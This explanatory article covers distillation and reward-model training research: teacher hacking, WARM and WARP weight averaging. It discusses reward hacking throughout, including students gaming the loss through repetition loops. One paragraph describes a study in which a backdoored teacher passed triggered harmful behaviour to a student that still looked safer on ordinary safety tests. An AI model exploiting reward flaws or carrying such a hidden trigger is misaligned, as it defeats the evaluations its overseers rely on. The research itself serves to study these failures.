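A teacher only approximates good responses, just as a reward model only approximates human judgement. Minimising reverse KL over whole responses amounts to reinforcement learning in which the reward for a response is its log probability under the teacher, with a bonus for variety. A student might therefore exploit flaws in its teacher, as a policy exploits flaws in its reward model.

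In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens. All but one worked at Google DeepMind, and the team includes Vieillard, from the on-policy distillation paper, and Ramé. They define teacher hacking as a student getting closer to the teacher while moving further from the ideal responses that the teacher approximates.

Nobody can measure the distance to ideal responses in practice, so the researchers used the responses of a third model, the oracle, in place of ideal responses, as Gao and colleagues had done for reward models. The oracle was a version of T5 with 3 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions. In the main experiment, it wrote responses to a set of news articles, and both the teacher (800 million parameters) and the student (250 million) learned from these. The student then learned from the teacher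 alone, over 50 epochs, or passes, through 200,000 prompts. Throughout, the researchers measured the student's KL divergence from the teacher and from the oracle on prompts kept out of training.

When the student trained on a fixed set of teacher-written responses, its distance to the teacher kept falling, but its distance to the oracle fell at first and then rose. The student was still getting better at imitating the teacher on new prompts, so this was not ordinary overfitting to the training data. The same thing happened in translation and instruction following, and with forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon losses.

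The distance to the oracle remained stable for the first one to three epochs before the damage appeared. The most effective fix was to generate new responses for every batch. Whether the teacher or the student generated them, both distances kept falling for all 50 epochs. Using new responses for only some batches also helped. When the student generated 10% of batches, the distance to the oracle levelled off instead of rising, and at 50% there was no hacking.

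Tiapkin and colleagues attribute this to diversity. To test the idea, they kept the fixed dataset the same size but used half as many prompts with two responses each, or a fifth as many with five each. The student's training loss and distance to the teacher hardly changed, but the student ended up further from the oracle. In translation, however, using fewer prompts made almost no difference, perhaps because those prompts were short sentences with little variety. Adding second and third responses to the full set of prompts helped on all three tasks.

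The researchers also suggest a warning sign of hacking that doesn't require an oracle. With fresh text, the distance to the teacher followed a straight line when plotted against training time on logarithmic scales. With fixed text, the plot bent away from a straight line at about the time hacking began. This could be useful to a company like Google, which can always measure the distance to its own teacher.

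If these results apply to Gemma 2, its on-policy distillation and its wide range of prompts from a million real conversations should both have offered some protection. Google hasn't disclosed how many epochs it trained for or how much of the text was fresh.

### Errors that the student inherits

Fresh text stops a student from moving further from the truth as it learns to imitate the teacher, but it doesn't correct the teacher's mistakes. A student that copies its teacher perfectly copies those mistakes too, so it ends up as far from the truth as the teacher is. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) analyses this case mathematically, using a teacher that misses part of the task. The student's imitation error keeps falling while its true error stalls.

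The experiment by Tiapkin and colleagues may understate this problem, because their teacher learned directly from the oracle and its mistakes came mostly from being a smaller model with limited data. The teachers that companies use have often been through RLHF. If a teacher's reward model overrated long answers, the teacher probably writes long answers, and the student will learn to do the same before its own reward model has scored anything. Distillation could therefore pass on the effects of the teacher's reward hacking. This is an inference, and no published work has tested it on Gemma.

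*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes more direct evidence that on-policy distillation can transmit hidden behaviour. Researchers gave the teacher a backdoor, so that a trigger in the prompt made it behave harmfully, and included the trigger in the student's training prompts. The student started without a backdoor but learned the harmful behaviour. It also became better at refusing harmful requests that lacked the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would have shown an improvement. The attack required tampering with both the teacher and the prompts, and the survey stresses that it is not evidence that backdoors arise by accident.

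### On-policy distillation in 2026

Gemma 2 was fairly early in using on-policy distillation. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* still describes training on fixed teacher text as the dominant approach, although work on on-policy methods has grown quickly. Much of the recent work is on mathematical reasoning, where responses are long and a program can check the answer. This work has complicated the finding that training on fresh text from the student prevents hacking.

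*Mismatch Matters* (2026) reports that a student trained on text it writes itself can lower its loss by repeating passages. If a response has repeated the same passage sixteen times, almost any language model will predict a seventeenth, so the student's and teacher's predictions match closely and the loss is tiny, although the response is useless. In a controlled test, sixteen repetitions reduced the KL divergence by a factor of 63. Students fell into such loops during training and tended to stay in them, even though neither the prompts nor the objective explicitly encouraged repetition.

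This doesn't necessarily contradict Tiapkin and colleagues. They capped summaries at 128 tokens and translations at 80, which leaves little room for loops. Responses to hard maths problems can run to thousands of tokens. The protection they found may therefore weaken for long responses, but I know of no experiment that varies length alone.

The outcome also depends on which student is paired with which teacher. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), one student's accuracy rose by 16.2 percentage points and its behaviour came to resemble the teacher's, while another collapsed into a narrow set of pathological responses. The teacher had favoured some of the pathological responses that the second student wrote before training, and the student accurately learned this preference.

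A teacher's probabilities can be a poor guide to correctness, even for ordinary solutions. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) compared correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems and found that, on some tasks, the teacher gave the incorrect solution a higher probability more than half the time. Doubling the teacher's size lowered that rate by only a few percentage points, and a larger teacher occasionally did worse.

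One response is to use the task reward to determine when the student should follow the teacher. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Aligned Distillation*, point out that a teacher may differ from its student in style, formatting or verbosity, and that copying these won't help the student solve more problems. Their method gives every token its own weight. It makes a trial update to the student, has the updated student attempt a separate set of problems, and checks the answers. It uses the results to estimate whether following the teacher at each token in the original batch would raise the reward. It then discards the trial update and makes a real one with the new weights. If a token's weight is negative, the update moves the student away from the teacher's preference at that token.

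The researchers trained two students from Alibaba's Qwen3 family with the same 30-billion-parameter teacher. The scores are average percentage accuracy on six sets of competition maths problems.

| Training method | 1.7B student | 4B student |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting student) | 13.39 | 52.38 |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward | 24.51 | 57.29 |
| On-policy distillation | 31.05 | 53.09 |
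| Reward-aligned distillation | 39.07 | 59.80 |
| Teacher | 65.18 | 65.18 |

Plain on-policy distillation more than doubled the weaker student's accuracy and beat reinforcement learning. It added less than a point to the stronger student's accuracy, although the teacher was still almost 13 points ahead. Evidently, a student can match its teacher more closely without solving many more problems, and this matters most once the student is already good.

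Weighting by reward helped in both cases, and negative weights were important to the improvement. When Chen and colleagues allowed only weights between 0 and 1, the smaller student's accuracy on four of the six sets fell from 32.71% to 25%. Simpler combinations of reward and distillation were less reliable, and two earlier methods of this kind left the 4B student slightly worse than before training.

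All the methods in the table generated the same number of training responses but took different amounts of time. For the 4B student, reward-aligned distillation took about 27 hours, compared with 12 for plain distillation and 15 for reinforcement learning. The paper's error margins come from sampling each trained model repeatedly, not from repeating the training, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

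The method works here because a program can check a maths answer or run a piece of code. Most requests to an assistant can't be checked this way, and Chen and colleagues leave learned rewards to future work. If a learned reward model replaced the program, its mistakes would determine which of the teacher's preferences the student followed, and the student could again learn to exploit those mistakes.

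## WARM: averaging several reward models into one

WARM, short for weight averaged reward models, replaces the single reward model in RLHF with one made by averaging the weights of several. Ramé and colleagues proposed it in January 2024, and Google later named it among the methods used for Gemma 3. The researchers wanted the benefits of a prediction ensemble while running only one network during reinforcement learning. They also argue that averaging weights has an advantage over averaging scores because it weakens whatever only some of the networks have learned, including wrong labels they memorized.

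### Training the models and merging them

WARM starts from a language model that has already been through SFT. The researchers swap its output layer for one that produces a single score, and at first they train only that new layer. They then make M copies of the model, train each one separately on the same preference data with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, and average their weights.

Averaging identical copies would achieve nothing, so the researchers vary the training in three ways. Each copy trains on the data in a different order. Each also gets its own hyperparameters, with a learning rate of 0.00001, 0.00004 or 0.0001 and a dropout rate of 5% or 10%. (Dropout randomly switches off part of the network at each training step.) Finally, the copies can start from different points in the 12,000-step SFT run. The researchers used the versions saved after 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 steps. They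 call this last method Baklava, after its diamond-shaped diagram. The starting points can't be too early, because a reward model that starts from a barely trained SFT model is much less accurate.

The runs don't need to communicate, so they can take place at the same time on separate machines. Many teams already train several reward models with different settings and keep only the best one, so for them WARM adds almost no computation.

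Ramé and colleagues also tried averaging two checkpoints from a single reward model's training, which needed less compute but helped less, because early checkpoints were too inaccurate and late ones were too similar to each other. *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off mathematically. It splits a model's weights into a mean, which repeated runs would share, and random noise. Averaging checkpoints from one run reduces the noise but also moves the model back towards an earlier stage of training. WARM avoids this problem because it averages only the final checkpoint of each run.

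### Linear mode connectivity

Averaging two networks gives a useful result only if the networks on the straight line between them also work. This property is known as linear mode connectivity. For two reward models with weights φ₁ and φ₂, it requires that, for every λ between 0 and 1,

accuracy((1 − λ)φ₁ + λφ₂) ≥ (1 − λ) × accuracy(φ₁) + λ × accuracy(φ₂)

Accuracy here means the share of comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. If one model is right 74% of the time and the other 76%, the averaged model has to be right at least 75% of the time, but it doesn't have to beat the better of the two.

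Ramé and colleagues trace the idea to two 2020 papers on image classification. In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues turned it into a practical method called model soups. They fine-tuned one pre-trained network several times with different hyperparameters and averaged the resulting weights instead of keeping only the best network. WARM is a model soup made of reward models. *Rewarded soups* (Ramé, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that averaging weights also works for policies trained by reinforcement learning, even when each policy had a different reward.

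Shared pre-training matters because it keeps the networks close together. The tiny network from the background section, which multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, shows why. Take two such networks and give both an input of 1. The average of their outputs exceeds the output of the averaged network by

(a₁ − a₂) × (b₁ − b₂) / 4

If the weights are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the gap is 1. If they are (1, 1) and (1.2, 1.1), the ensemble outputs 1.16 and the averaged network 1.155, so the gap is only 0.005. Halving both differences between the weights cuts the gap to a quarter, so it soon becomes negligible as the networks get closer. Rame and colleagues prove a similar result for larger networks whose weights stay close together. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only a little, whereas training from scratch can change them a lot. Training only the new output layer at first also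 helps keep the weights close, because it stops the rest of the network from changing more than it needs to.

Researchers have observed linear mode connectivity, but nobody has proved that it holds for large networks in general. Ramé and colleagues tested it by varying λ from 0 to 1 between pairs of reward models and measuring accuracy on summaries unlike those in the training data. The condition held, and averaging helped more when the two models differed more. But all the accuracies lay between about 75.8% and 76.5%, so the improvement was well under one percentage point. Ensembling the predictions of the same pairs gave almost the same accuracy.

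For the version of the paper published at ICML, a machine learning conference, Ramé and colleagues also tested the condition on data from the AI company Anthropic, where people compared responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that it held. They also averaged a reward model trained only on helpfulness with one trained only on harmlessness, and the averaged model could judge both.

### Keeping what the runs share

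Weight averaging approximates a prediction ensemble and takes less compute to run. Ramé and colleagues noticed that it also often does slightly better than the ensemble on unfamiliar data, and they offer a mathematical explanation.

In a simplified reward model with two layers, the first layer detects features of a response and the second weights them. In each training run, the first layer learns to detect feature j with probability p_j. The second layer gives weight only to features that the first detects, so feature j adds its full strength, s_j, to the score if it was learned and nothing otherwise.

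A prediction ensemble averages the finished scores. With a very large number of runs, feature j contributes its strength multiplied by the share of runs that learned it:

prediction ensemble: p_j × s_j

Weight averaging treats each layer separately. After averaging, the first layer detects the feature at a fraction p_j of full strength, and the second layer also gives it a fraction p_j of its full weight. The two fractions multiply:

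weight averaging: p_j × p_j × s_j = p_j² × s_j

If half the runs learned a feature, it has a weight of 0.5 in the ensemble but only 0.25 after weight averaging. This reduction is proportionally larger for rarer features.

| Share of runs that learned the feature | Weight in a prediction ensemble | Weight after weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
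| 10% | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Suppose every run has learned to reward a summary for including the main point of the original post. Some runs have also learned to reward quirks of wording for no good reason. There are twenty such quirks, each rewarded as strongly as the main point but learned by only one run in ten. Summary A includes the main point and none of the quirks, while summary B misses the main point and contains all twenty quirks. The ensemble scores A at 1 and B at 2, so it ranks the worse summary higher. The averaged model scores A at 1 and B at only 0.2.

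A summary like B would rarely appear by chance. But reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring responses, so a policy trained against the ensemble would gradually learn to produce such quirks because they raise its score.

Ramé and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why weight averaging should help with wrong labels. To fit a mislabeled comparison, a reward model has to rely on some accidental detail of the two responses, and different runs will probably rely on different details. Averaging suppresses these details because they are rare features. They also suggest that the averaged reward changes more smoothly when the wording of a response changes slightly, which would make reinforcement learning more stable, but they didn't measure this directly.

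### How far the assumptions hold

The p² result depends on assumptions that a real reward model doesn't meet. It assumes that the features don't overlap, that each input consists of those features plus a little noise, and that training data is unlimited, so that the second layer can reach the ideal weights. It also assumes an average over infinitely many runs.

The last of these is easy to correct for. After averaging M runs, the expected weight of a feature is p² + p(1 − p)/M. When p is 0.5, this gives 0.375 for two runs, 0.29 for six and 0.275 for ten, compared with 0.5 for an ensemble of any size. Averaging two models gives half of the theoretical benefit, and averaging six gives most of it.

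The formula doesn't cover overlapping features, which are harder to handle. Longer summaries, for example, tend to include more of the important facts, so a reward model can't cleanly separate length from completeness.

I think the least realistic assumption is that each run learns a feature either completely or not at all. All the copies start from the same pre-trained network, which can already detect most of what a reward model needs, so they are more likely to differ in how heavily they rely on a feature. Suppose half the runs give a feature a strength of 0.8 in each of the two layers, and the other half give it 1.2. The ensemble's weight is then the average of 0.64 and 1.44, which is 1.04, and weight averaging gives 1, about 4% less. If half the runs had missed the feature entirely, weight averaging would give it half the ensemble's weight.

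The two parts of the theory are also in some tension. Linear mode connectivity requires networks that are close together, and averaging the weights of such networks gives nearly the same scores as averaging their predictions. But the p² effect is large only when the networks differ a lot. WARM has to work somewhere in between, and Ramé and colleagues describe a delicate trade-off between connectivity and diversity.

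Real networks also have many more than two layers. The researchers note that with L layers the weight would become p^L if the same assumptions held at each. That can't be literally true of large models. In a 20-layer network, a feature learned by 90% of runs would keep only 12% of its strength, and the averaged model would behave very differently from the ensemble. But in the experiments, the two had almost the same accuracy. The ICML version leaves the analysis under weaker assumptions to future work.

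The formula implies that weight averaging is more robust than an ensemble only if we also assume that rare features are mostly bad. In the mathematical setup, every feature points towards the correct answer, so both methods would get every comparison right. The assumption is plausible for memorised errors, but a run might also be unusual because it has learned something subtle and valuable. Suppose all the runs reward length, and one in five has also learned to spot factual errors. Length then counts five times as much as accuracy in the ensemble, and 25 times as much after weight averaging.

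The theory by Wang and colleagues offers an explanation that doesn't require features to be either on or off. If each reward model's weights are a shared mean plus independent noise, averaging M models leaves the mean unchanged and divides the noise variance by M. Applying the theory to reward models is only an analogy, though, because their paper is about how well pre-training checkpoints survive compression to lower numerical precision. The theory also gives no reason to expect weight averaging to beat an ensemble, since averaging predictions reduces noise too.

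### Training with a quarter of the labels swapped

Ramé and colleagues tested their explanation on a standard summarisation task with a dataset of 123,000 Reddit posts. OpenAI's GPT-3 models had written the competing summaries. The preference labels came from PaLM-L, a large Google language model, which reasoned step by step before choosing and compared each pair in both orders to keep position from affecting the result. The researchers say human labels would have been ideal but more expensive, and they cite earlier work in which labels generated this way were about as good.

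The reward models were PaLM-XXS, a much smaller model from the same family. To test them on unfamiliar text, the researchers built a set of 92,000 comparisons between summaries generated by versions of PaLM-XS, a model between the other two in size. Some versions had only been pre-trained, while others had also been through SFT or RLHF.

The researchers then swapped 25% of the training labels at random and trained pairs of reward models on the corrupted data. For each pair, they compared averaging the two models' weights with averaging their predictions.

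| Data | Weight averaging compared with the ensemble |
|---|---|
| Training pairs with swapped labels | Agreed less often with the wrong label |
| Training pairs with correct labels | Slightly less accurate |
| New pairs similar to the training data | About as accurate, or slightly more |
| New pairs from other models | More accurate |

As the theory predicts, the averaged model fits its training data less closely, including the labelling errors, and does better on data it hasn't seen. If averaging simply made the reward model better at everything, it would also have improved accuracy on the correctly labelled training pairs, but it didn't.

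The effects were small, however: the weight average agreed with swapped labels less often than the ensemble did by at most about six percentage points, and its advantage on unfamiliar summaries was at most about two points. The averaged models still remembered many of the wrong labels. Their agreement with the swapped labels ranged from roughly a third to more than half, depending on the pair of reward models. A model that had memorised nothing and was right about 77% of the time, as these were on new data, would have agreed with only about 23% of them.

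Random swaps are also the kind of error WARM should handle best. The swapped labels follow no pattern, so a model can fit them only through incidental details. The test doesn't cover biases that labellers share, such as a preference for longer responses.

### Choosing among sampled summaries

For the main experiments, Ramé and colleagues trained ten reward models and ranked them by accuracy on the unfamiliar summaries. WARM with M = 2 averages the best two, and WARM with M = 6 averages the best six. Choosing models by rank worked better than choosing them at random. The researchers suspect that considering models one at a time and keeping only those that improve the average, as is done for some model soups, would work even better. They compared WARM with each of the best two reward models alone and with a prediction ensemble of those two.

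The first experiments used the reward models for Best-of-N. A PaLM policy generated 8 candidate summaries for each of 15,000 posts, and a T5-based policy generated 1,000 for each of 1,000 posts. Best-of-N moves the output away from the original policy by a KL divergence of roughly log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.2 for 8 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. The T5 experiment therefore put much more optimization pressure on the reward models.

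The researchers judged the chosen summaries with two models. The first was a PaLM-XS reward model, which provided a control reward. It was larger than the models under test, had been pre-trained separately, and got 80.1% of the unfamiliar comparisons right. The second was PaLM-L, which had supplied the training labels.

On the control reward, WARM beat both the single reward models and the ensemble, and averaging six models worked better than averaging two. PaLM-L rated the summaries WARM selected above randomly selected ones up to 92.5% of the time. No other method won more than half of its comparisons against WARM with six models. WARM's advantage was larger when the labels were worse, as the theory suggests. The weakest alternative won almost 40% of the T5 comparisons with clean labels, but around 30% with a quarter of the labels swapped.

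Accuracy on a fixed test set can be a poor guide to how well a reward model works in use. The second most accurate single model chose better T5 summaries than the most accurate one. Test accuracy measures how often a reward model is right on typical pairs, whereas Best-of-N depends on how it ranks the few summaries with the highest scores. This difference may also explain how WARM can help noticeably in use while barely changing accuracy.

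Ramé and colleagues also repeated Gao and colleagues' setup, in which the control reward model labels the training data, and WARM again performed better. They preferred PaLM-L's labels for the main experiments because they considered those labels more realistic, and because training on the control model's labels changed how much the reward models differed from one another.

### Reinforcement learning and the 79.4% win rate

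In the most important experiments, the researchers used the reward models to train a policy, PaLM-XS. They trained it with a variant of REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, and the usual KL penalty. The control reward was the same as before.

With a single reward model, the control reward rose and then collapsed. WARM reached a higher peak and collapsed later. Averaging six models worked better than averaging two. Averaging ten delayed the collapse further but didn't raise the peak, perhaps because the last four models were individually less accurate. The policies trained against the two-model ensemble began reward hacking early and ended with a much lower control reward than those trained with WARM, even when WARM also used two models. WARM also did better when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

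WARM worked best with a weaker KL penalty than a single reward model did. The researchers' explanation is that a more reliable reward lets the policy move further from its starting point before reward hacking begins. Averaging may also shrink the differences between scores, as the p² formula implies, which would make the same penalty stronger relative to the reward, so it would have to be reduced. This can't explain all of WARM's benefit, because policies trained with WARM also achieved a higher control reward at the same KL divergence.

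The headline result is a 79.4% win rate for a policy trained against WARM with six reward models over one trained against the best single reward model, with PaLM-L judging their summaries. The WARM policy had trained for 3,500 steps and the other for 3,000. Both reward models had learned from clean labels. In Bradley-Terry terms, the win rate corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.35.

The number is less impressive than it sounds. The WARM policy was chosen because it scored highest of all in PaLM-L's comparisons with the SFT model, winning 99.8% of them. Using the same judge to choose a checkpoint and to report its result favours that checkpoint a little. The researchers also give no margin of error. But the choice of checkpoint doesn't explain the whole result, because WARM policies beat the same opponent over a wide range of training steps, even with only two reward models.

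PaLM-L also supplied the labels used to train the reward models. The experiment therefore shows that WARM helps a policy write summaries that PaLM-L rates highly, which is evidence about human preferences only as far as PaLM-L's ratings match people's. A win rate of 99.8% over the SFT model could mean that the summaries were much better, or that they had some feature PaLM-L nearly always rates highly, such as extra length. The paper doesn't report the length of the summaries, which would have been a simple check.

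The comparison with prediction ensembles is also incomplete. Ramé and colleagues tested an ensemble of only two models, because larger ones took too much computation. WARM clearly did better with two models, but we don't know whether averaging the weights of six models gives a better reward than averaging their scores. WARM still needs less computation, which is a fair reason to prefer it in practice.

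### A bias that every model has

WARM's main limitation against reward hacking is that a feature every run has learned keeps its full weight in the average, whether it is useful or harmful. This follows from the theory, in which weight averaging weakens only what the runs don't have in common. Ramé and colleagues give the example of summary length. If each reward model relies mainly on length, the average will probably do the same.

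This is a serious problem because their reward models all start from one pre-trained network and learn from one set of comparisons. Changing the data order or the learning rate can change which accidental details a model picks up, but it can't remove a preference that runs through the labels. If labellers chose the longer response in 70% of comparisons, every model trains on labels with that same skew.

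Ramé and colleagues suggest that it might help to average reward models trained on preferences from different groups of labellers, whose biases may differ. The merged helpfulness and harmlessness models suggest this is feasible, but they didn't test whether such an average is harder to exploit. For biases that remain, they point to other techniques, such as retraining the last layer or penalising features that aren't reliable across different kinds of data.

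The researchers acknowledge that prediction ensembles allow more variety, because they can combine models with different architectures and different pre-training, which weight averaging can't. An ensemble also shows when its members disagree. If five reward models give a response scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 9, the disagreement suggests that one of them is wrong, and the training program could lower the reward to discourage the policy from writing similar responses. WARM produces only one score, so it gives no sign of disagreement. Ramé and colleagues reply that, in earlier work, averaging the scores often did about as well as methods that took disagreement into account.

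## WARP: averaging policies during and after reinforcement learning

WARM changes how the reward model is made but not how the policy is trained. Five months later, *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024), short for weight averaged rewarded policies, applied weight averaging to the policy itself. Each round of WARP averages weights in three ways: to form the anchor, to merge separately trained policies, and to move partway back to the starting weights.

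### The trade-off between reward and KL

*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains that keeping the policy near the SFT model, the usual anchor, stops its responses from drifting away from those the reward model was trained to score. But a strong pull towards the SFT model also limits how much RLHF can improve on it. Ramé and colleagues saw both problems, drift and limited improvement, when they trained Gemma 7B with an SFT anchor and different penalty strengths.

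| Penalty strength β | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | Reward rose very quickly, but the KL divergence reached 200 after about 1,000 steps and the researchers stopped the run |
| 0.01 | Reward levelled off at about −0.46 |
| 0.1 | Reward levelled off at about −0.62 |

Only differences between rewards matter, so the negative values have no special meaning. A KL divergence of 200 is very large. Spread evenly over a 400-token response, it would mean each token was about 1.6 times as probable as under the SFT model.

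Besides reward hacking, a policy that moves so far can forget abilities it learned in pre-training, and its responses become more alike. When the researchers sampled pairs of responses from the same policy, the two responses were more similar as the KL divergence increased.

A policy can nearly always gain some reward by increasing its KL divergence from the SFT model, so reward alone is a poor basis for comparing training methods. Ramé and colleagues plot reward against this KL and prefer the method that gets more reward at the same KL. The best available combinations form a curve called the Pareto front, along which reward can't increase unless KL does too.

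### An anchor that follows the policy

WARP replaces the fixed SFT anchor with an EMA of the policy's own weights. After every training step, the anchor moves 1% of the way towards the current policy:

θ_anchor ← (1 − μ) × θ_anchor + μ × θ_policy, with μ = 0.01

One passage in the paper gives μ as 0.1, but the others give 0.01. The anchor starts out identical to the SFT model. With μ at 0.01, the original SFT weights make up 37% of the anchor after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. The main runs lasted 9,000 steps, so for most of that time the penalty compared the policy with a recent version of itself.

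Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, work out how such an anchor behaves if conditions change slowly during training. The policy first pulls ahead of the anchor. The penalty grows with the gap until the two move at the same speed. According to their equations, that speed, as a fraction of what it would be without a penalty, is

μ / (μ + αβλ)

where α is the learning rate and λ measures how strongly the policy's probabilities react to a weight change in a given direction. If μ is 0.01 and αβλ is 0.09, the policy moves at 10% of its unpenalised speed. With a fixed anchor, μ is zero and so is the speed. The policy eventually stops, which is what the levelling-off in the table looks like.

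An EMA anchor therefore limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it can go. If the policy can exploit a flaw in the reward model, the anchor delays this but does not rule it out. Limiting the number of training steps is an important safeguard because it limits how far the policy moves.

The formula also fits one of the ablations in *WARP*. The speed depends on β and μ only through their ratio, so halving μ should have the same effect as doubling β. Ramé and colleagues found that lowering μ to 0.005 and raising β to 0.2 had similar effects. Both slightly improved the reward at a given KL and slowed training.

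The researchers suggest that the EMA anchor may also help by pulling the policy towards a slightly better version of itself, as distillation pulls a student towards a teacher, because averaging weights over many steps often gives a better network than the latest weights alone. To check whether the averaged policies were better, they also kept an EMA of each policy in the runs with an SFT anchor. The averaged policies matched or beat the originals in reward at a given KL.

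With β = 0.1, the EMA anchor gave a better curve than any of the fixed anchors. An SFT anchor with β = 0.01 kept up at low KL but levelled off after that. The EMA anchor also needs no extra memory, because it replaces the stored SFT model.

### Merging perpendicular task vectors

The EMA comes from a single run, so the weights it averages are all quite similar. To get more variety, Ramé and colleagues train M policies separately from the same starting weights, each with its own EMA anchor. The runs differ only in the order of the prompts. Each produces a task vector, the difference between its final weights and the starting weights:

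δ₁ = θ₁ − θ_start and δ₂ = θ₂ − θ_start

A plain average of two policies adds half of each task vector to the starting weights. WARP uses spherical linear interpolation instead, usually called SLERP. If Ω is the angle between the task vectors, the merged policy is

θ_merged = θ_start + [sin((1 − λ)Ω) / sin Ω] × δ₁ + [sin(λΩ) / sin Ω] × δ₂

Here λ (not the λ in Zhang and Ba's formula) sets the relative weights of the two policies. WARP uses λ = 0.5, which weights them equally.

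Suppose the task vectors are perpendicular and each has length 1, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their plain average is (0.5, 0.5), which has length √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71. The merged policy is therefore only 71% as far from the start as either original. In the SLERP formula, both fractions equal sin 45° / sin 90°, or about 0.71, so the result is (0.71, 0.71), which has length 1.

This matters because both policies have learned to increase the reward. As a rough model, suppose reward rises in proportion to movement along each task vector, while KL rises with the square of the distance. Zhang and Ba use the same quadratic approximation for KL, which holds when the movement is small. If each policy on its own has a reward gain of 1 and a KL of 1, merging gives:

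| Policy | Reward gain | KL |
|---|---|---|
| Either policy alone | 1 | 1 |
| Plain average | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 |
| SLERP | 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 | 1 |

The plain average gets the same reward at half the KL, and SLERP gets 41% more reward at the same KL. The experiments roughly followed this pattern. SLERP produced a policy with a higher reward than either original and a slightly higher KL. Plain averaging mainly reduced the KL and raised the reward less than SLERP did.

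The calculation depends on the task vectors being at right angles. Ramé and colleagues measured the angles between them in all 28 layers of Gemma 7B and found that they were close to 90°. The vectors also had similar lengths. Earlier work on supervised fine-tuning had found angles between 40° and 80°. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning produces larger angles because each policy trains on its own responses, whereas supervised models all imitate the same text.

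The complete weights of the two policies, by contrast, point in almost exactly the same direction, because fine-tuning changes them so little. Applying SLERP to them is therefore nearly the same as plain averaging, and the researchers confirmed that it performs similarly. They apply SLERP to the task vectors instead, one layer at a time.

Plain averaging shrinks the movement further as the number of policies grows. With M perpendicular task vectors of equal length, the average is 1/√M times the length of each one, or 0.45 times for five policies. SLERP avoids this, but its formula covers only two policies, so WARP merges the first two, then merges the result with the third, and so on. The policies don't get quite equal weight. With three perpendicular task vectors, the first two each get 0.61 and the third gets 0.5. Ramé and colleagues call the procedure "certainly" suboptimal, although the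 results varied little.

The same arithmetic applies to bad habits. In the rough model, a habit that only one of two policies has learned keeps 71% of its strength under SLERP. If both policies have learned to write longer answers through different weight changes, those changes add up and the habit becomes 1.41 times as strong. WARP could therefore amplify a shared flaw, whereas WARM at worst preserves a flaw that all its reward models share. The researchers did not test this prediction directly.

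### Partway back to the start

The merged policy has a high reward but also a high KL, so WARP moves it back towards the starting weights:

θ_new = (1 − η) × θ_start + η × θ_merged

Ramé and colleagues call this linear interpolation towards initialization, or LITI. The value of η ranges from 0, which restores the initialization, to 1, which leaves the merged policy unchanged. They usually set it to 0.3, so for two perpendicular task vectors, the new policy keeps about 21% of each (0.3 × 0.71).

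Moving back helps if KL falls faster than reward, and the researchers argue that it should. If the model's outputs change roughly in proportion to its weights, moving 30% of the way from the start to the merged policy adds at most about 30% of the merged policy's KL. They also assume that this move achieves at least 30% of the reward gain, which they observed but didn't prove. The new policy would then lie on or above the straight line between the start and the merged policy on a graph of reward against KL.

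Such a line is easy to beat, because ordinary training also tends to gain reward quickly at first and more slowly later. The more useful result is that, in experiments, the policies found by moving back had a higher reward than those the original runs passed through at the same KL.

LITI also makes the choice between SLERP and plain averaging less important. For two perpendicular task vectors of equal length, both methods move in the same direction from the starting policy, but SLERP goes 1.41 times as far. Extending the plain average by that factor would give the same policy. Ramé and colleagues tried extending plain averages up to twice their length. The results matched SLERP at low KL but were worse at high KL, perhaps because real task vectors aren't exactly perpendicular or equally long in every layer. SLERP is also more convenient, since the same η moves the policy a similar distance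 however many policies are merged.

### From one round to the next

A full round of WARP works like this:

1. Make M copies of the starting policy, and give each an EMA anchor that begins at the same weights.
2. Train the copies separately against the same reward model.
3. Merge the trained policies with SLERP.
4. Move from the starting weights 30% of the way towards the merged policy, and begin the next round there.

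After the last round, the researchers interpolate between the original SFT model and the final merged policy. This gives a range of policies without further training, and a developer can choose one with a suitable balance of reward and KL.

Between rounds, η works like a learning rate. When the researchers started the second round from η = 0.5 instead of 0.3, the results were better at high KL but worse below a KL of about 65. A smaller η is better for a team that can run more rounds. The researchers also ran two policies from each of these starting points and merged all four, which worked better still but took twice the compute.

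### The Gemma 7B experiments

The main experiments used Gemma 7B, a set of conversation prompts and a variant of REINFORCE, the algorithm also used for WARM. Each training step used a batch of 128 responses. Two policies were trained in each of five rounds, which lasted 9,000, 7,000, 7,000, 5,000 and 5,000 steps.

Ramé and colleagues trained the policies with the largest reward model available to them. They had no stronger model to use as a control reward, so their curves of reward against KL show scores from the same model they used in training. They acknowledge that this model matches human preferences well only at low KL and that a policy can hack it at higher KL.

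On those curves, the choices they tested had the following effects.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| SFT anchor instead of an EMA anchor | Reward levels off early, or KL grows very quickly |
| Plain averaging instead of SLERP | Similar at low KL, less reward at high KL |
| LITI with one policy instead of two | Much smaller gain |
| Average of four checkpoints from one run before LITI | No improvement |
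| More policies, up to five | More reward at a given KL |
| Longer training before the merge | Better at high KL, and also at low KL with a smaller η |
| LITI towards the SFT model instead of the round's starting point | Similar |

The checkpoints came from steps 6,000 to 9,000 of a single run and, as with WARM, averaging them worked less well than averaging models from independent runs. Most of the benefit seems to depend on merging policies trained separately, which is also the part that takes the most compute.

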